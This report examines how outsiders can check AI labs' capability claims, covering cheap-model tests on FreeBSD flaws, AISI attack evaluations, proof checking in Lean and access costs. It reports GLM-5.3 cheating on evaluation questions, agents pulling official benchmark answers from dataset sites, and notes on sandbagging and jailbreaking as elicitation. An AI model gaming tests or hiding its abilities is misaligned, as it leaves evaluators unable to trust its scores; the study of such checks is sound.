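False alarms were the larger problem in clearbluejar's test. Gemma's first run ended with 30 findings that the pipeline marked as valid. The author read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the showcase flaw. The author then added a step to check whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and gpt-oss-20b's from 21 to 4. The step also kept the showcase flaw in all five trials in which clearbluejar supplied that finding. Because the author designed the step after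 reading the false alarms, it needs testing on other code. The experiments cost about $12 in total.

Fort also ran the pipeline on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model. Hundreds of findings survived the automated review. Fort examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, which may have run on stronger models, and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer had confirmed at least one by the time Fort wrote. AISLE spent less than $100 on model use for all of this work, not counting human time.

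Nobody knew about these defects beforehand, so nobody could have steered the model towards them. The kernel scan is therefore better evidence of discovery than any test on the showcase flaw. But it doesn't show that a cheap model would have ranked the showcase flaw among its top 30 or 40 findings, as a reviewer with limited time would need.

Provos's harness also found new flaws in four widely used open-source projects. The open-weight model GLM 5.1 found one that was 18 years old, although Provos used the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 to assess its severity. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet 4.6 and $150 with Opus 4.6. A good harness lowered the level of ability a model needed, but a smaller model still could not run the process at all.

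For the 1998 OpenBSD flaw, Provos had to guide Opus 4.6 by hand from Sonnet's written report to a working demonstration. Provos then improved the harness and says it ran the next investigations without manual steering.

Tests of cheaper models need to count false alarms as well as successes. flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer* describes the cheapest reported success, a run that produced eight findings for $0.75. Two matched flaws from Anthropic's showcase, but the author had not verified the other six, so any of them could be false alarms.

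### Exploits and complete attacks

No cheaper model exploited the FreeBSD flaw unaided in these tests. Fort asked the models how they would do it and got plausible plans, but did not try any of them. Vidoc didn't attempt an exploit. The closest result came from the security company Calif.io, which built a working exploit with Opus 4.6 in four hours, according to flyingpenguin. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an outside company had done this with Opus 4.6, but say that the model needed human guidance. An expert with an older model could therefore produce the same kind of result. That is a serious ability, but Anthropic's claim was that a model could now do this without human guidance.

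Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. AISI had access to Mythos Preview and could compare it with older models on long attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks and completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model, with the same number of attempts and the same token limit.

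Epoch AI explains that some early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the 6 out of 10 mentioned earlier was for a newer version, whose results AISI published in May.

AISI's results independently support the claim that Mythos Preview was better at carrying out long attacks without help. They provide little evidence about its ability to find unknown flaws in source code, because AISI built its networks to be vulnerable. The networks also had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that it could break into a well-defended organisation.

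The lead in building exploits did not last long. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could also build complete exploits on its own. In Anthropic's comparison on 100 tasks, quoted by Willison (2026), GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. If each model made one attempt per task, the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be due to chance.

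Z.ai's own figures show a larger gap with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the exploit-building test ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5 (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The two were almost level on CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the evaluator Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating on some questions, so its scores need checking against its logs.

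A substitution test should state when it was run, because cheaper models' failure to build exploits in April is weak evidence of what such models could do by the autumn. Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of the flaws Anthropic showcased, which makes those examples less useful for testing whether a model can find flaws itself.

### Was the ability already widespread?

Fort argues that ordinary models could already find flaws if a good system narrowed the search. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws, though expressly not at writing exploits. Fort counts three published FreeBSD flaws for each company, with AISLE finding its three after Anthropic had searched the same code. OpenSSL's April 2026 release credited AISLE with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one of those five.

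These counts are good evidence that AISLE can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. But they also depend on how much each company spent, where it looked and how many findings were still confidential, so they are poor evidence that the models are equally good.

Fort also argues that narrowing the search is not cheating, since Anthropic's harness ranked the files and gave each copy of the model a different one. This is a fair defence of tests that start from a whole file, but a weaker one of the original test, in which people who already knew the answer chose the function and wrote the prompt. Mythos Preview, by contrast, ranked the files itself and had to deal with false leads from hundreds of them.

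Critics replied that AISLE had removed the hard part of the task. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* (2026), one reader compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. This criticism is right about the first test, and Brower's check showed that most of the models could not reliably do even the easier task. But the criticism is too dismissive of the later work, in which AISLE and Provos used cheaper models to find flaws that nobody had pointed out to them.

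Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and called Mythos Preview a major advance in building exploits, but found it unclear how much better the model was at discovering flaws. The number of serious flaws reported at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

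In a more modest result, Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Epoch AI suggests that the model's advantage in discovery may lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws matter. If so, a test that counts only detections would miss most of the difference between Mythos Preview and a cheaper model.

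The outside tests also lack a direct comparison with Mythos Preview, because neither AISLE nor Semgrep could run it. Nobody can say whether it would have beaten 13 out of 18 on the flawed file or 6 out of 18 on the repaired function. Anthropic's thousand OpenBSD runs don't provide that comparison, because they were spread over many files and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many covered the one with the flaw. Anthropic or one of its partners could make the comparison by running Mythos Preview on both versions of the FreeBSD code, with the same prompts and number of runs as AISLE, and publishing every verdict.

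## Checking a proof, a program or a discovery directly

Outsiders who can't run a model can still check what it produced. Some results are hard to find but easy to confirm, like the combination of a safe. One person with a laptop can verify these without trusting the company that announced them.

### The seeds of the NIST curves

ECDSA is a widely used method of signing digital messages, based on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. The US standards agency NIST adopted it in 2000 with a list of recommended curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a number called a seed for each curve without saying where it came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve it could secretly break. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the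 seeds from a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

An internal Claude model found a duller answer: the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes checking this with a separate program. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier. The method has three steps:

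1. Give the generator the current time, as a count of seconds since 1970.
2. Read its output 20 bytes at a time, and treat each block of 20 bytes as a possible seed.
3. Scramble the block with a standard function, SHA-1, derive a curve from the result, and move on to the next block if the curve fails the required tests.

Six starting times produce ten published seeds, including those of all five main curves.

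| Starting time (UTC) | Published seeds | Valid but unpublished seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997, 15:49:03 | 3 | 5 |
| 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 3, including P-192 | 2 |
| 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | P-521 | 0 |
| 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | P-256 | 1 |
| 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | P-384 | 0 |
| 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | P-224 | 3 |

Luck can't explain the match. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 (roughly 2^26), and the successful blocks all came within the first 7,026 (roughly 2^13) after the starting time. The search therefore covers about 2^39 blocks, while a 20-byte seed has 2^160 possible values. The chance that an unrelated seed would turn up in the search is about 2^−121, or less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

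The explanation still has a gap, because the method yields 21 valid seeds and Valsorda found no good reason why only ten were published. The NSA could in theory have chosen among the 21. But even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had only about 2^30 options. The best-known theory of a backdoor required 2^70.

### What a proof checker verifies

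Checking a long mathematical proof can take a specialist weeks, and AI now writes proofs faster than specialists can read them. Proof checkers let a computer do most of this work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the proof checker mathematicians use most, a statement is a type (a category of object), and a proof is an object of that type. A small core program, the kernel, confirms that the object has that type, and the check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

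Formal proofs used to be very laborious. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) provides instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results.

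A person must still check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the headline. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates a mismatch with a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean nevertheless accepts it as well-formed.

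People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If the statement mistakenly required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a statement with no content.

Some statements are hard to check because they depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena reports that the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and that Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Buzzard's best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against a wrong definition of one group, which would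 usually leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false and impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence against a definition so broad that it lets extra groups onto the list.

Whoever checks a proof must also run the code. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Code that runs can still have gaps, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof in Lean or add assumptions. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, which exposes both. In 2026, Lean had a bug that affected the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. A second, separately written checking program would reduce the risk from such bugs.

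### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% came with some Lean code. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised additional formal proofs as it obtained them.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and therefore a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, and proof checkers catch errors of this kind. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 14 other proofs that needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research mathematics. These counts don't establish an error rate, because specialists can't read hundreds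 of papers in a few days.

Lean code did not always mean that a computer had checked the main result. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. In mid-November, nobody had yet systematically checked many of the other formal statements, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

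Outsiders can divide up this work. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, marks which groups of papers have formal proofs. A specialist can then read the formal statements, which are usually far shorter than the proofs, and spend the remaining time on papers without formal proofs.

Those papers, unusually, cost more to check than to produce. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing, and a specialist who spends a week on one manuscript costs more than that. Formalising the manuscript with AI, as Taylor suggests, may be cheaper, but someone still has to read the resulting statement.

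### A famous hypothesis falls

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. A formula with *n* true-or-false variables has 2^*n* combinations to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but the hypothesis held that even the best would need at least 2^(*cn*) in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation by its AI. Anthropic also posted one, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The *o(n)* in its title means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

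Outsiders have to check the proof, because running such an algorithm on examples would do little to settle a claim about how its running time grows as *n* increases without limit. OpenAI's proof came with a Lean version, and Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The simpler proofs are an especially strong kind of output check. They establish the result even if the original has a flaw in its argument or its formal statement, and more people can follow them. They may borrow the AI's main idea, but this matters little because a reader can check each step regardless of where it came from.

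### How the result came about

A correct result doesn't show how it was produced. Valsorda's program confirms the starting times, but not that Claude found them quickly or alone. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model took under 30 minutes and that the Anthropic employee who posed the problem did not mention the joke-sentence theory. Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic with solving the riddle, including Steve Weis, who had earlier written an article about the origin of the seeds. The ten may have done little more than pose the question and confirm the answer, but only a record of the session could show that.

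OpenAI disclosed details of its process that the manuscripts alone could not show. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Two results did not follow the standard procedure, and a person edited the write-up of one of them for readability. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs, along with summaries of the model's reasoning. Outsiders could not rerun even those prompts, because OpenAI had not released the model.

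A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI laboratories to publish the prompts, time and computing power used for each result, and to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models. OpenAI said that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, and that it had drawn on the group's advice.

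The number of failures also has to come from the developer. OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. The difference matters to a mathematician deciding whether to try the model on a new problem, though it doesn't make any of the proofs less correct. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, including them raises the cost of each of the 372 results to roughly $1,100 to $11,000, about 11 times the estimate for a successful attempt alone.

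A proof checker also doesn't compare a proof with earlier work, but experts can sometimes recognise the source. Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as following a 1995 exposition of the original argument, instead of the modern proof that Buzzard had been formalising. This doesn't weaken Anthropic's claim to have formalised a known theorem, though it would matter a great deal for a claim to have discovered a new one. OpenAI has committed to improving the citations in future releases, which would make it easier to see what its model took from other people's work.

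Anthropic's claim to a biological discovery led to a dispute over its novelty and how much people had helped. In September 2026, the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026) that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

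Anthropic had already told The New York Times, for *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If so, the Copenhagen team's conversations did not reach the search through either route. But this doesn't answer the point about human guidance. Two groups searching similar data may also have found the same thing independently.

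Laboratory work on the enzymes might reveal what the system does, which was still unknown in early October. It could not show which of these explanations is right, because the DNA sequences would be the same whether Claude found them alone or with a biologist's help. Dated copies of the instructions given to the agents, or a dated draft from Copenhagen, would be much better evidence. Until one side publishes such records, the dispute is a reason to doubt how independently Claude worked, but not to doubt that the enzymes exist.

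### Cryptographic weaknesses with the methods withheld

Outsiders can't check an output that the developer withholds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Each cost about $100,000 to find, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic could describe both publicly, which allowed cryptographers to check them.

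By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders almost nothing to test when they announced their results on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement, they said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Withholding the methods is reasonable if publication would help attackers.

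Some indirect evidence supports the claim. Both companies brought their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027, which is a costly step to take for publicity alone. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The July attacks also make it more plausible that AI could find weaknesses of this kind.

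The most direct support comes from Britain's NCSC. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. If the NCSC's mathematicians worked through the attacks themselves, this was a real output check, carried out in private. If they relied on the American assessment, the confirmation mostly repeats evidence the US government already had. Either way, it supports the claim that the weaknesses exist but provides little evidence of how much of the work the models did.

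The public also can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Bloomingbit relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard used in online finance, and this rules out one of the worst possibilities.

Outsiders can check some attacks without learning the method. An outsider could create a secret key, publish only the matching public key, and challenge the company to recover the secret one. Anyone could confirm the answer in seconds. But the challenge would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would work only if the attack was fast enough to carry out in practice. It would be safer for the companies to publish a digital fingerprint of each written method now and the method itself once the affected systems have been replaced. Outsiders could then confirm that the companies had the methods in December 2026 and check whether they work.

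## What outside researchers can reach and what it costs

Checking a proof requires only the proof and someone able to judge it. Reruns, extensions and substitution tests require a model, a set of tasks, a harness and money, and outside researchers often lack at least one of these.

### Models that outsiders can't run

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so most outside testers had to use cheaper models. Fort, whose company competes with Anthropic at finding software flaws, describes the partners as a handful of trusted organisations based in the United States, and writes that a US government directive later cut off access for non-US nationals worldwide. Outsiders also couldn't try OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model on problems they chose, which would have been a fairer test of how often it succeeds.

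Companies can also withdraw models after release. Peters would have liked to include GPT-4 and early versions of Gemini and Claude in the hacking study, but they were no longer available. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost exactly the average release date of the seven models in Peters's trend. A point in the middle of a trend line hardly affects its slope, so including GPT-4 would have left the five-month doubling time about the same. But it would have helped to show whether growth had been steady or had sped up partway, as Lyptus later found. Peters could still run a downloaded copy of GPT-2, which is older than any of the missing models, because OpenAI had released its weights.

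Even a model that is still on sale may have changed. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and found that some providers swap the weights behind a model's name without notice. Services that resell many companies' models may also serve a compressed version under the same name. AISI's results for Mythos Preview come from two versions, and the later one did better. Anyone who compares a new result with AISI's first figure may be comparing two different versions of the model.

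Updates can also break a harness. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI removed one setting from o3 and o4-mini, and several harnesses that relied on it stopped working. Crashes are easy to notice, but some harnesses fail without an error and make the model look weaker than it is.

### Private tasks and missing harnesses

Only about 15% of METR's 228 tasks, or around 34, are public. An outsider who ran a model once on each public task would get a pass rate with a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for the full set. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon drops when the public tasks are excluded, which suggests they may not be typical. AISI keeps all its hacking tasks private.

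Keeping test tasks private protects against contamination and cheating during a test. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents taking AssistantBench, a test of web research, obtained the official answers from a dataset site or a paper. Private tasks prevent this, but readers have to trust the evaluator's choice of tasks and its grading. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing old tasks once the strongest models pass them every time, because those tasks no longer help to tell strong models apart.

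An unpublished harness can make more work for a replicator than a private task does. Few people would reconstruct a model's tools, as Mavrin did for gpt-oss-20b, just to check a few published scores.

### Refusals, identity checks and terms of use

Governments are particularly interested in independent tests of hacking and biology, the subjects companies restrict most. Refusals, like those that disrupted outside tests of Claude Fable 5, are most likely on tasks that resemble real misuse, so a tester with ordinary customer access may underestimate the abilities that worry governments.

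Some companies offer fuller access to people who prove who they are. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) lists an Anthropic verification programme that gives eligible life-science organisations specialised access. A verified laboratory and a hobbyist could therefore get different biology scores from what appears to be the same model.

Contracts add a legal risk. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibited outside research on safety and trustworthiness, so researchers risked a ban or a lawsuit. It also says the terms prohibited jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. This affects capability testing because a refusal hides what a model can do, and getting past it is a form of elicitation.

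### The companies' reasons

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains why companies resist giving outsiders more access. Greater access can expose trade secrets and private data. Even ordinary queries can help someone extract training data, find a jailbreak or train a rival model on the answers (distillation). Anthropic's main worry with Mythos Preview was misuse.

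These reasons justify some limits better than others. The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep an exploit-building model from the public, though its developer could still run outside researchers' tests on it. Distillation usually takes far more output than one benchmark run produces, so it is a weak reason to turn away a known researcher. Trade secrets may justify withholding a harness's code, but they hardly justify withholding the token budget or the number of attempts, which a replicator needs and which reveal little about how the model works.

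Goyal and colleagues also measured how much different kinds of access help. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could access. In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, and extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the classifier's internal layers. In another, the auditor had to detect when a developer had substituted the response to a different input, and internal access was decisive. Detecting language models' lies required access to one internal layer, and further layers added little.

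None of these tasks measured capability, and two of them used small classifiers instead of language models. Even so, the results suggest when deeper access is worth seeking. Most capability claims concern what a model can produce, so an outsider can test them with ordinary access and enough money, but finding out whether a model is deliberately underperforming may require access to its internals.

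### The price of a benchmark run

Published costs of running a benchmark range from less than a dollar to about $14,000 per model. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle construction companies' finances, is among the cheapest. *EarthVerse* (2026), on earth science and natural hazards, costs thousands of dollars with the strongest models, and *AutoformBench* (2026), on translating advanced mathematics into Lean, costs even more. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives prices for several programming benchmarks.

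| Benchmark | Scope | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench | 40 tasks, five attempts each, one model | $0.78 to $2.98 for open-weight models; an estimated $12 to $57 for Claude models |
| ScienceAgentBench (Kapoor and colleagues) | One evaluation, average across models | $13 |
| Online Mind2Web (Kapoor and colleagues) | One evaluation, average across models | Over $450 |
| SWE-bench Verified (EarlyEval) | One pass, frontier model | Several hundred dollars |
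| SWE-bench Multimodal (EarlyEval) | One pass, most expensive of three frontier models | Over $2,200 |
| EarthVerse | One evaluation | $44 for DeepSeek V4 Flash; $3,272 for Claude Fable 5 |
| AutoformBench | 341 tasks, average of nine models | About $14,000 |

Even a well-funded group has to skip some evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, but did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, because they expected that alone to cost about $20,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that such costs have priced many academics out of benchmarking and helped private firms such as Artificial Analysis to take it over.

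Failed runs are especially expensive. In AutoformBench, they cost about $57 each, compared with about $28 for successful runs, and accounted for 61.8% of the $125,606 total. Checking a success rate means paying for the failed runs too, often over several passes through the benchmark. Measuring a SWE-bench Verified score to within one percentage point takes 18 or more passes, which would cost at least $9,000 at $500 a pass.

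Human baselines add to the cost. At METR's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, three successful eight-hour attempts at each of AISI's six long tasks would cost $7,200 to $14,400 in wages, not counting bonuses, failed attempts and recruitment.

Peters paid for the first hacking study personally. The cost limited the choice of models and tasks, kept the token budgets low and ruled out repeated attempts. Seven of the nine models attempted the 190 contest tasks, for a total of 1,330 agent runs. At the average of $1.84 per run in Kapoor and colleagues' tests, also from 2025, those runs would have cost about $2,400. Peters probably spent less because of the study's low limits on tool calls. The same number of runs at AutoformBench's average of $41 would cost about $54,000. The tasks are very different, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much more a hobbyist would pay to run long tasks instead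 of short ones.

A small budget also leads testers to pick cheaper models, shorter runs and fewer attempts, each of which tends to make AI look less capable. AISI's tests with larger token budgets showed how big the effect can be. A low score from an outside tester is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports the budget.

Outside researchers can save money by using subscriptions or stopping runs early. *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting test, used coding subscriptions at about $220 a month each and estimated that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. However, the provider's product then supplies the harness. EarlyEval predicts a run's outcome partway through and stops it early, which largely preserves the ranking of models. Because it doesn't verify the successes it predicts, it is better for comparing models than for confirming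 that one of them solved a task.

### Letting AI agents do the work

Much of the cost of replication is labour. Kapoor and colleagues found that, without the shared software they later built, setting up a single agent benchmark could take a person a week. AI agents can now do much of this kind of work. The largest trial so far is in economics, because its leading journals require authors to publish their data and code.

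*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied a language model to 4,452 such packages from five top journals. The workflow reruns each article's calculations, compares the results with the published numbers and tests how sensitive the results are to small changes in the data. It then looks for faster methods and useful extensions. Earlier large studies of reproducibility had mostly covered dozens or hundreds of articles.

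For 3,460 articles (78%), the workflow flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendix. A discrepancy can be a minor mismatch in an appendix, so this percentage doesn't measure how many articles reached wrong conclusions. The count is provisional because Schwartz and colleagues are still revising the workflow as they learn from individual cases, and they have finished less of the computing for appendices than for articles.

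They also found that removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of 1,908 articles. This result, too, may be less serious than it sounds, because an estimate close to zero can double without changing anyone's view of the article.

Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models and benefits from evidence that they help scientists. The three economists disclose the contract and state that Anthropic does not endorse the results. Their plan to release the workflow matters more than the disclosure, because other economists could then rerun it on articles they know well.

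Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how many errors AI checkers could find in policy research. The best models found about 30% in early 2025 and about five in six by February 2026. In July 2026, one model found 99% on tests with single errors. The price of finding half the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

A checker that finds nearly every error may still raise many false alarms, as most of the cheap models did on the repaired FreeBSD code. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) cites an exercise by The Economist and the company Refine on 100 papers accepted by top journals. AI models, with a human reviewer looking for serious errors, flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

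An audit of astrophysics papers went worse, and experts ended up spending their time correcting the AI. The audit used Claude Opus 5.5 and reported 872 major errors. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) found that the detailed checks had covered only 659 of the 50,000 papers in the headline. Durrett also asked an astrophysicist, Paul Torrey, to look at several of the claims, and Torrey judged that the first was not an error. The audited paper had perhaps been generous in saying that its simulations matched observations, but it had evidence for this, and Claude's "correction" relied on a calibration that specialists generally avoid using alone.

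Agents could still help a lot in checking AI capability claims, especially by reanalysing results and getting old harnesses to run. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes a sensible division of labour: a language model coordinates the work and ordinary code does the calculations, so a person can rerun them without the model. But AI developers seldom publish the equivalent of an economics replication package for agents to work from, and an agent can't reduce the price of running a frontier model or supply reliable measurements of how long tasks take people.

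### How far the remedies have got

The oldest proposal is a legal safe harbour, a promise by companies not to ban or sue people who test their models in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, leading companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later few had done much about it.

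The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that OpenAI responded to an early draft of its proposal by extending protections to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests, but without an explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic protected only research on traditional security problems, such as account break-ins, and reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher whose results embarrass either company has little assurance of protection.

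In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a security company, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that other organisations can adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* explains that the safe harbour also covers people who study safety and unexpected behaviour. It protects researchers only where the system's owner has adopted it. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research, which gives American researchers some protection but doesn't stop a company from closing their accounts.

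Researcher access programmes are more common than safe harbours and provide free or discounted use of the models, which a safe harbour can't. Lavinda examined ten that were open in September 2026. Nine stated who could apply, and five accepted only certain types of institution, which could exclude a lone hobbyist. Six didn't state how long access lasts. Lavinda's own award of a 25-seat workspace stalled at a university whose policy required a review of even free AI tools. After 18 days, the request had produced an automatic ticket but no decision. This is only one case, but the company could count the award as access while the research team still had no permission to use it.

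Free credits also leave the provider in control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reviewed the programmes that twelve African evaluation projects had used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial ones published its rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages, depended on five short-term sources of money and credits. A team in that position might hesitate to publish a harsh result just before reapplying, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

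Governments' joint tests can leave some participants just as dependent on others. For a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself. The automatic graders disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to investigate the Kiswahili errors but had no documented way to rerun the test.

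Efforts to archive old models have made less progress. Peters asked laboratories to let safety researchers use withdrawn models. This would take some of the companies' computing power but reveal little about their current products. For now, the dependable archive is the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

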